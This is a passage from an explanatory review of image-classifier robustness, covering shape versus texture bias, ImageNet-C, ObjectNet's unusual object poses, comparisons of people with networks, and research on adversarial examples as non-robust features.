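|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

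With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when images had little texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% when shuffling disrupted local shape. People kept 76% in that condition. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape and has no inherent texture bias. A modern training procedure more than doubled the 28% without changing the network's design, so the weakness depends largely on training. Modern training often covers or replaces parts of images, which may have helped by making shuffled pieces more familiar.

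The main difficulty is that the alterations aren't equally strong. On Burgert and colleagues' own measures, a bilateral filter leaves about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while 6-by-6 shuffling leaves only 18% of the shape. Even a network that used both cues equally would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling.

Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the edges from an 8-by-8 shuffle onto photographs whose pieces were still in place. The basic ResNet-50 scored 54% on these and 7% on the shuffled photographs, so the edges alone could account for about half of the loss. They acknowledge that their methods only reduce cues and may add artefacts. The control does show, as they argue, that shuffling has an effect beyond that of the edges, but it also makes the 28% hard to interpret as a measure of local shape alone.

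The results also depend on the choice of photographs. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 with high confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, average accuracy with reduced texture was 62% of the original, compared with about 80% in the main experiment. Disrupting local shape still reduced accuracy more, to 24% of the original, and had the larger effect in 88% of the categories. However, networks relied heavily on texture in satellite photographs and on colour in several collections of medical images.

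Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, 2025) used the same general approach and got nearly the opposite result. They reduced texture with a filter that spreads colour along edges but hardly across them, applied in 16,384 small steps. To disrupt shape, they divided each picture into 32 irregular cells and filled each cell with a random piece of the picture. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, correctly identified 99% of the original pictures, 33% of those with reduced texture and 85% of those with scrambled shape.

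The cells average about 40 pixels across, close to the 37-pixel squares of a 6-by-6 grid, so the size of the pieces doesn't explain the difference. The two studies also used different networks, photographs and scoring rules, and the results don't show which difference mattered most. But a claim that a network relies more on shape than on texture needs to specify how each cue was removed.

### REFINED-BIAS

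Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both designs. When they asked people to identify the shape and the texture in the cue-conflict images, people identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. People may therefore have preferred shape partly because the textures were hard to recognise.

Their second complaint is that the formula ignores how often a network identifies either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A network's shape bias can also rise merely because it has become worse at recognising texture. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several networks with less and less numerical precision, the networks became less accurate, yet their shape bias on the cue-conflict images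 rose.

The test also uses only 16 categories, while the networks choose among 1,000. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, its answer counts as "cat" because rabbit isn't one of the 16. With all 1,000 categories available, ImageNet-trained networks identified the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

Kim and colleagues object that Burgert and colleagues' method doesn't fully account for fine texture and still depends on ratios. The objection about ratios is weaker against this method than against the cue-conflict test, because Burgert and colleagues report a separate figure for each cue. It is more telling that the method did not show the expected increase in shape preference in networks trained specifically to use shape.

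Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate images. Its 6,000 images cover ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. The shape images show white contours on black. The texture images are made of rearranged patches from inside the object, so they contain none of its outline. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

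Instead of counting correct answers, the test looks at how high the network ranks the correct category among all 1,000. If $r_i$ is this rank for image $i$ and there are $N$ images, the sensitivity to a cue is

$$sensitivity = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Kim and colleagues measure a network's sensitivity to shape and to texture separately. Each sensitivity is the average, across images, of one divided by the rank the network gives the correct category. A network that ranks the correct category first, second and fourth on three images therefore has a sensitivity of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. They also calculate a shape preference, which is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. They argue that the preference is informative only alongside the sensitivities, although some of their own comparisons use the preference alone.

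On this test, an ordinary ResNet-50 showed almost no preference between texture and shape, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both cues. On the cue-conflict images, higher accuracy went with a texture preference when the researchers varied the training, but with a shape preference when they varied the design. On REFINED-BIAS, higher accuracy went with a shape preference in both cases.

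The new test has its own problems. Because the shape images and the texture images show different categories, a network's preference depends partly on which categories the researchers picked, and adding less distinctive ones made the results mixed. White contours on black are also unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, much as silhouettes were in the 2018 study. ImageNet-trained networks were right on 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images, which is far better than on the cue-conflict images, but unfamiliarity could still be affecting the results. Kim and colleagues also validate the test partly by checking that its results match their expectations about each training method, which assumes those expectations are correct.

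Convolutional networks do not have to rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues had already shown that different training images can reverse the preference, and an ordinary ResNet-50 appears balanced between texture and shape on a test that shows one cue at a time. But people and ordinary networks still answer very differently when the two cues conflict, and the basic ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people did from every alteration that Burgert and colleagues tried.

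Part of the disagreement is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape, while Burgert and colleagues count the contours of small parts as local shape. A network that recognises an elephant from a small patch of wrinkled ear could therefore count as evidence for either side.

### Whether shape bias makes networks more robust

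The practical argument for shape bias was that it should help with damaged images. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It contains ImageNet validation images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. For each kind, the benchmark compares a network's errors with AlexNet's, and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 kinds:

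$$mCE = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{E_c}{E_c^{AlexNet}}$$

Here $E_c$ is the network's error on corruption $c$, averaged over the five strengths. If a network gets 60% of snowy images wrong and AlexNet gets 80% wrong, the network's corruption error for snow is 75, where lower is better.

Geirhos and colleagues report these results for ResNet-50. The second column is top-1 accuracy on clean ImageNet images in percent, and all the columns after it are corruption errors:

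| Training images | Clean accuracy | mCE | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Brightness | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 56.6 | 76.8 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 | 79.0 | 89.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 69.7 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 55.7 | 73.2 |

The network trained only on stylised images, which had the shape bias of 81%, was slightly worse overall than the ordinary one. It did better on noise but worse on most kinds of blur, on brightness changes and on JPEG compression. Its overall result partly reflects its lower accuracy on clean images, because the mCE also counts errors that the network would have made without corruption. Training on both collections gave the best mCE and lowered 13 of the 15 corruption errors. Stylised images are therefore useful as data augmentation,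 but these results don't show that shape bias is the reason.

Other kinds of augmentation improve robustness without replacing textures with those of paintings. AugMix applies several random chains of simple edits to a photograph, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colour levels, and blends the results with the original. It also penalises the network when its answers for the original and the altered copies differ. Kim and colleagues found that a group of such methods, including AugMix, increased shape preference on their test. Shape preference could cause the robustness, or the network could become robust simply because it has seen many kinds of altered images.

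Mummadi and colleagues investigated this in 2021. As Burgert and colleagues summarise it, they found that stylisation may improve robustness independently of shape bias. Heinert and colleagues report something similar from a comparison of 43 classifiers, in which a higher shape bias did not necessarily mean greater robustness. They propose a different predictor, which averages a network's accuracy without texture and its accuracy without shape, then divides by its accuracy on the original images. Four of their convolutional networks illustrate the difference:

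| Network | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Heinert and colleagues' predictor | Robustness to distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt L | 0.348 | 0.907 | 0.784 |
| RegNetY | 0.456 | 0.895 | 0.708 |
| ResNeXt101 | 0.391 | 0.777 | 0.680 |
| DPN92 | 0.263 | 0.585 | 0.588 |

The most robust of the four networks has the third-highest shape bias, but the predictor ranks all four correctly by robustness. A network that can recognise objects from either shape or texture alone seems to handle distortions better than one that merely prefers shape.

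The best case for a link between shape bias and robustness comes from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Newborns have blurred vision, see little colour and detect only strong contrasts. Lu and colleagues imitated this by degrading the training images heavily at first and then less and less, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. To simulate weak contrast sensitivity, they decomposed each image into wave patterns of different widths and deleted the faint ones, lowering the threshold as the simulated age increased.

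On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the new method raised these to 70% and 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the most shape-biased version reached 90%, about the level of a four-year-old child. The researchers also tested the balanced version on images degraded in 16 ways. When the degradation was strong, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on defects such as pixelation. Unlike the network trained on stylised images, it was not weak on blurred images.

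Lu and colleagues then tested the three parts of the method separately. Simulating contrast sensitivity alone gave a shape bias of 73%, while blur alone gave 41%. Contrast sensitivity also contributed most to robustness, so shape bias and robustness rose together. But the same training produced both, and some of the robustness seems to come from familiarity with similar distortions, since training with blur alone helped mainly against blurred and compressed images.

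They also tested whether a high shape bias means that a network can recognise shapes in general. Their test images hide an abstract shape in a natural scene, so that only the arrangement of the scene's parts reveals it. The most shape-biased version recognised 36% of the shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images recognised 14%, not much more than the 9% of an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore score highly on the cue-conflict images but still be poor at recognising shapes that extend across a whole picture.

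For some categories, shape bias is a disadvantage. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared a standard ResNeXt-50 with a version whose templates cover a wider area of the image, which encourages it to use shape. They retrained only the last layer of each on several small image collections. The shape-biased version was 3.1 percentage points more accurate on sketches, but on dog breeds it was only 45.0% accurate, compared with 71.5% for the standard version. Breeds often have similar outlines and differ in their coats.

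Sawada and colleagues suggest measuring in advance how much a collection depends on texture by smoothing its images and checking how much they change. Sketches hardly change (a similarity of 0.999), while dog photographs change a lot (0.699). They recommend a shape-biased network when the similarity is above 0.8, a threshold based on only six small collections. A less resource-intensive way of inducing shape bias that they tried reduced accuracy on sketches by 0.9 points, even though sketches had the highest similarity.

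## ObjectNet: household objects in unusual positions

The cat with elephant skin still has an ordinary cat's outline. If somebody lays a chair on its back and photographs it from above, the texture stays the same but the outline changes, so a classifier that relies on shape can fail too. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *ObjectNet* with 50,000 new photographs of household objects in randomly assigned positions.

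### Assigning the pose, the room and the camera angle

ImageNet's photographs came from the web, and chairs in the pictures people choose to share there are usually upright. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. The instructions for each photograph specified one of 50 rotations of the object, one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom) and one of three camera positions (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side).

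The worker first read a short description of an object and confirmed that they had one. Their phone then showed an animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from a usual position into the required one. The box stayed on the screen while the worker lined up the object with it. The researchers showed no example pictures because these might have led workers to choose typical-looking objects. Workers could match the required rotation to within about 20 degrees.

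Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 photographs. The researchers removed almost half, often because a worker without the object had photographed a picture of one on a screen. The rest cover 313 kinds of object, with about 160 photographs of each. There are 600 combinations of rotation, room and camera position, so each kind of object is missing most of them. The collection also leaves out things that people can't easily or safely move, such as beds and fire alarms.

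ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet can therefore be tested only on the 113 kinds of object that are also ImageNet categories.

### The drop and the three controls

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). Accuracy on ObjectNet was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 categories, for both top-1 and top-5 answers. On ImageNetV2, where only the photographs were new, the drop had been 11 to 14 points. ResNet-152 recognised 29% of the ObjectNet photographs. Newer networks did better on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, but the gap between the two did not narrow. In a preliminary test, seven people asked to identify the objects in a scene were right about 95% of the time.

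To find out how much each control mattered, the researchers compared ResNet-152's accuracy under the best and worst settings. The difference was about 15 points for the room, 20 for the object's rotation and 15 for the camera position. These figures are not shares of the drop, and they are probably too high. For each category, the researchers ranked the settings from best to worst and then averaged across categories by rank. This produces a difference even if the setting has no effect, because one room always comes out on top by luck. With 41 photographs per room and a true accuracy of 29% everywhere, chance alone would separate the best room from the worst by about 15 points on average. For the three camera positions, it would be about 10. (Chance matters less for categories that the network nearly always or nearly never recognises.)

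Barbu and colleagues also report that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels when they keep only the better settings, but that comparison has the same weakness.

A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the difficulty is more than an unfamiliar style of photograph. The researchers made an exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of its photographs. Accuracy on the shared categories rose from 29% to 39% with 8 training photographs per category, 45% with 16, and 50% with 64. On eleven other image collections, 8 photographs per category had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. However, the 21-point gain with 64 photographs is still considerable, and retraining only the last layer can't give a network features that it lacks.

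### Borji's objection

Barbu and colleagues gave each network the whole photograph. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argues that this confuses recognising an object with finding it in a cluttered scene. ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up. If an ObjectNet photograph shows several objects, naming one other than the labelled object counts as an error, as with the ox and the barn in ImageNet.

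Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared categories and tested six networks on only the contents of the boxes. Their accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole photographs. When he ran his own code on both versions, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the crops. His code scored lower on whole photographs than the original study had, possibly because he did not combine a network's answers for several altered copies of each image. Cropping had an especially large effect for bananas, raising accuracy from 27% to 70%.

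Subtracting 10 to 15 points from the original drop leaves roughly 25 to 35 points. Borji's more generous estimate adds 30 points to the best published result, which still leaves a gap of at least 15 points. He concludes that ObjectNet is much harder than ImageNet, even with the objects isolated.

However, the crops don't prove that clutter was the problem, because cropping also removes the room and makes the object larger, and Borji had not counted the objects in each picture. Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as mostly centred and many of the backgrounds as uncluttered. In ordinary use, nobody draws a box around the object for the classifier.

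Isolating the object improves accuracy even when training and test images match, which suggests that ImageNet networks' training on close-ups is not the only reason crops help. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) trained and tested a separate network on each of three versions of 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlines drawn around the objects. Accuracy was 66.9% on whole scenes, 78.0% on crops and 80.3% on crops with the background blacked out. The last difference is only about seven photographs, because each network had 300 test images. All three networks had also first been trained on ImageNet, so its close-ups may still have affected the results.

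Some of ObjectNet's photographs are poor tests of object recognition. Borji found wrong labels, objects he considered extremely hard for people to recognise, and categories that are easy to mix up, such as bath towels and dishrags.

### Why a new view is hard

Cropping a photograph doesn't change the orientation of the chair in it. A convolutional network applies the same templates across the image, which helps when an object moves sideways, but it has no comparable mechanism for rotation. It learns to give two views of a chair the same label only if its training data include enough examples of both, or of something similar. Web photographs show many upright chairs but very few upside-down ones.

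Rotation within the picture is an easier problem than rotation of the object in depth. Turning a photograph on its side only moves its pixels, so engineers can add turned copies to the training set. Turning the object towards the camera hides some surfaces and reveals others that the original photograph does not show. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study by two of its authors, Abbas and Deny, who compared 37 networks. Those trained on turned copies did well when the picture turned but still had trouble when the object turned in depth. Networks did worst at 90 degrees from the usual pose.

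Simple geometry shows how much a turn in depth can change. If an object of length $L$ turns by an angle $\theta$ towards a distant camera, its length in the picture shrinks to

$$L\cos\theta$$

From the front, a flat object 60 cm long and 20 cm wide looks three times as long as it is wide. After a turn of 80 degrees, its visible length is 60 × 0.17, or about 10 cm. It now looks twice as wide as it is long, so a feature that responds to long, thin outlines no longer detects it.

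Alcorn, Li and colleagues used 3D computer models of familiar objects to look for such failures in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018). According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), their method used the network's own weights to search for poses it would misclassify, and the change of pose did not have to be small. This kind of search can show that such poses exist, but not how common they are. Abbas and Deny's results on random poses give some idea of the frequency. The best of their 37 networks, a version of EfficientNet trained partly on about 300 million extra images, misclassified 14.5% of these poses.

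More varied training photographs cannot prevent every error. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examined nine foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of data and reused for many tasks. It distinguishes uncommon views, such as a cushion from an odd angle, from accidental ones, such as a painting seen so nearly edge-on that its structure disappears. Training can make an uncommon view familiar, but an accidental view contains little information about the object. The paper also cites earlier work in which the robustness of models trained on images and text varied with the viewpoints in their training data.

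### People and networks on the same poses

Ollikka and colleagues compared people with networks directly. They took 3D models from 51 ImageNet categories, all of which EfficientNet recognised when upright, and rendered each in 180 random rotations without a background. For each object they chose one rotated view that EfficientNet recognised and, if there was one, a view that it did not. EfficientNet recognised every view of six objects, so the final set has 51 upright images, 51 rotated images that it recognised and 45 that it did not.

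Each question offered two answers, the correct category and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's own guesses. Guessing therefore gives 50%. Half of the 24 observers saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering coloured noise, which interrupts further processing of the image. Later they saw the images again with no time limit and took about two seconds each. The table gives accuracy in percent:

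| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
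| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

(SigLIP is a successor to CLIP. The six models below the image-only networks other than SigLIP are chat models that accept images. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, and newer versions may do much better.)

The five image-only networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects turned by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the images does not explain the networks' errors. The selection of images is a more serious worry, since EfficientNet had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated ones. The five networks averaged 54.2% on those and 80.0% on the others. People were right nearly 100% of the time on both kinds, so the networks still did worse than people when the images EfficientNet had misclassified are left out.

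The Gemini models matched people who had unlimited time, and it isn't clear why. Google may have trained them on more images or on more rotated objects. The 3D models were also available online, so Gemini's training data may have included them. Unlike image-only networks, chat models receive both possible answers before responding, which could help them reinterpret a confusing picture. But the Claude models had the same advantage and did poorly.

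People may need the extra time because the brain also sends signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones, which could help it interpret an unfamiliar view. The image-only networks process each picture in one pass of fixed length. Ollikka and colleagues suggest adding such feedback to networks, but their experiment cannot show whether people improve because of feedback or simply because a longer look gives the brain more evidence. Eye movements are unlikely to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds, because the brain processes that guide them take longer than that.

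### Measuring whether errors agree

People who saw the images for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the image-only networks. This doesn't mean that they failed on the same images. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time will agree on most images anyway, simply because both are usually right. Error consistency corrects for this. Let $c_{obs}$ be the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

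$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Two observers with 70% accuracy would be expected by chance to be both right or both wrong on 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 of the images. If the actual share is 0.79, $\kappa$ is 0.21/0.42 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

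Ollikka and colleagues found that the five networks' errors agreed with one another significantly more than with people's. Part of this agreement probably comes from the selection of images, because images that fooled one network also tended to fool the others. All the networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the networks could, probably by using the surface pattern. These errors fit the earlier findings on shape bias, but the experiment did not vary texture and structure separately.

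Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied error consistency to 31 networks, using pictures with distortions such as noise, blur and low contrast. Their pictures do not include objects turned in depth, so the results may not apply to unusual poses. They also used misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers choose the same wrong category for images they both get wrong, again corrected for chance. If one observer calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a bear, error consistency counts this as agreement, but misclassification agreement does not.

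A distortion that makes pictures slightly harder may produce different errors from one that makes them almost unrecognisable. Xu and colleagues therefore graded each distortion by its effect on people. They converted each accuracy $a$ to $\ln(a/(1-a))$ and calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{mean on distorted images} - \text{mean on clean images}}{\text{standard deviation on clean images}}$$

On clean images, the mean was 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 70% has a converted value of 0.85 and therefore a score of about −4.6. The researchers sorted the distortions into four groups by this score and left out the most severe group, where people were only guessing.

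Models trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, had the most human-like errors overall. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers when the distortion was moderate, and less human-like ones when it was severe. Xu and colleagues count EfficientNet, which is convolutional, among the transformers, but it is only one of nine networks in that group. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. The models also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of design.

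### Larger models and additional views

Abbas and Deny found that larger training sets generally helped, but they were not enough in Ollikka and colleagues' test, where the best of the five image-only networks had trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures and recognised only 70.1% of the rotated objects. A larger set of web photographs contains more unusual views, but usual views still make up most of it.

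*Perception Encoder* (2025) describes models trained on images with text and then on video. They do well on a broader group of ImageNet robustness tests, averaging 86.6 without training on labelled examples for those tests. This average doesn't show how well the models recognise objects in unusual poses. Video could help with such poses, because a moving camera shows an object from several sides, but the average doesn't separate the effect of video from that of the other training data or model size.

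A more specific test suggests that models still struggle with changes in viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) examined how well models' features match across different views of an object, which is a different task from naming the object. Performance typically fell as the views moved further apart. DINOv3, a recent model trained on images without labels, was generally the best, but for coat racks and guitar stands it was one of the worst at the most extreme angles. SigLIP 2 is newer than CLIP, but its performance fell much more at extreme angles.

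The most direct remedy is to add the missing views to the training set. A program can render a 3D model of a chair from any angle, and every picture comes with the correct label. However, a network may learn features that work on rendered chairs but not on photographs of real ones. The near-perfect scores at 10 degrees show that networks trained on photographs can recognise rendered objects, but networks trained on rendered objects may not recognise photographs. Training on real photographs avoids this risk. Barbu and colleagues' method of assigning poses to workers could produce them, but it would cost more than rendering.

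Multi-view training goes further and tells the network which pictures show the same object. One way to do this is to add a penalty to the loss. If $h(v_1)$ and $h(v_2)$ are the lists of features that the network computes from two views, the new loss is

$$loss(v_1) + loss(v_2) + \lambda\,\|h(v_1) - h(v_2)\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary loss is satisfied once both views get the label "chair", even if the network uses unrelated features for each. The penalty favours features that stay the same as the chair turns. If $\lambda$ is too large, the network may discard details that are visible from only one side, such as the face of a watch. It could also take a shortcut, because two photographs of a chair in the same room share a background, and features of the room satisfy the penalty as well as features of the chair do. Changing the room between views would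 remove that shortcut.

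## Adversarial examples: predictive patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The change is usually too small for people to notice. The input margin is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, so it measures how close the nearest adversarial example is to the original image.

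There are two common ways to measure a change to an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The maximum change is the largest change to any single value. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

### How tiny changes add up

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose that cat's lead over dog is a weighted sum of these values, and that the weights average 0.001 in size. An attacker lowers every value with a positive weight by 1/255 and raises every value with a negative weight by the same amount. This is one brightness step in an ordinary image file, and nobody would see it. But every one of the changes reduces the lead, and together they reduce it by

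$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 0.59$$

If cat led by 1.0, it now leads by 0.41. Changes of 2/255 would put dog ahead. The input margin, measured as a maximum change, is 1.0/150.5, or about 1.7/255. Random changes of 1/255 would mostly cancel out and typically move the lead by only about 0.0015, so a network can cope well with faint noise and still be easy to attack.

Neural networks are nonlinear, but they often behave almost linearly when their input changes only slightly. In an attack called projected gradient descent, a program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. It uses the gradient to change the pixels slightly, scales the total change back if it exceeds the limit, and repeats.

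The arithmetic explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that allow it. Many researchers had blamed overfitting or the large number of pixels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weights respond to patterns that do predict the label.

### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two categories, coded as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and for features scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label:

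$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

An invented example shows why a classifier would use a pattern that people cannot see. Suppose each photograph gives two independent numbers. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it separates cats from dogs better. The most accurate rule weights each number by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40, and is right 98.7% of the time.

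For a typical cat the total is 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the second number by 0.2 changes the total to 1 − 40 × 0.1 = −3, and accuracy under this attack falls to 9%. A classifier that used only the first number would be right 84.1% of the time on unaltered images and 78.8% of the time if that number were changed by 0.2. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy on unaltered images, so it favours the fragile rule that uses both numbers.

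### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only fragile features pointed to the right categories:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. They gave every training image a new target category. In one version the target was random. In the other it was always the next category on the list, so every deer became a "dog" and every bird a "cat".
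3. They altered each image by projected gradient descent until the network favoured the target. The change had a length of at most 0.5, which is about 2/255 per value if spread evenly.
4. They labelled the altered image with its target. To a person, the result is a picture of a deer with the label "dog".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary test images with their true labels.

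They also did this with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animals into nine categories. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, next category as target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because a network that learned from what is visible in those training images would give wrong answers. It would call every deer in the test set a dog, for example. The new network made this kind of error on 16.2% of the test images, but it gave the true category on 43.7%. It must have learned the faint patterns that the attack had added to the "dog" images, and the same patterns must occur in ordinary photographs of dogs.

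As a control, the researchers made the altered images with a network trained to resist such attacks. The new network then assigned only 5.8% of test images to their true category and 65.5% to the shifted one.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the fragile features instead. They adjusted a random training image until an attack-resistant network computed nearly the same last-layer features for it as for another image, such as one of a particular frog, and then labelled the result "frog". An ordinary network trained on such images had an accuracy of 85.4%, which fell to 21.9% under attacks of length 0.5. The same attacks reduced the accuracy of a network trained on the original images to zero. The training method was ordinary, so part of the weakness comes from the data.

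Fragile features could also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images that looked mislabelled. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Features or defects

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the journal *Distill*, identified a weakness in the version with random targets. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but the attack then pushes it slightly upwards in every image labelled "cat", which restores a faint correlation. A linear classifier trained on these images using only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. When trained on the version with shifted labels, it reached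 6.8%, which is below chance, so this leakage does not explain the 43.7% accuracy obtained with that version.

Another reply, Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), shows that adding a meaningless, fragile pattern to a robust feature can produce a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust, although only the robust part is useful. The experiment with shifted labels makes this an unlikely explanation for the results, because an attack would reverse only the meaningless part, and a network could not learn the true categories from that.

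Wallace suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one through its mistakes. The original team replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one isn't copying weights. It may well be copying features, but this would not help on ordinary test images unless the features were useful.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. His attack pushed one network towards the wrong category while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. With a maximum change of 8/255, it fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary attacks fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. When he trained networks on the altered images with shifted labels, the results on CIFAR-10 were as follows, in percent:

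| Attack used to alter the images | Gives true category | Gives shifted category |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's | 2.5 | 75.9 |

Even with the ordinary attack, the network followed the visible object more often than the hidden pattern, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. Nakkiran used a smaller network and a different limit on the change. When the limit was on the change's length, the network again followed the hidden pattern more often, by 33.2% to 27.3%. Fragile features are enough for a network to learn from, but whether it relies on them more than on visible features depends on the set-up.

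Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, in which a network must tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But 10% of the training labels were wrong, and when he trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of them, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network could fit the wrong labels only if its scores changed very steeply between similar images. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

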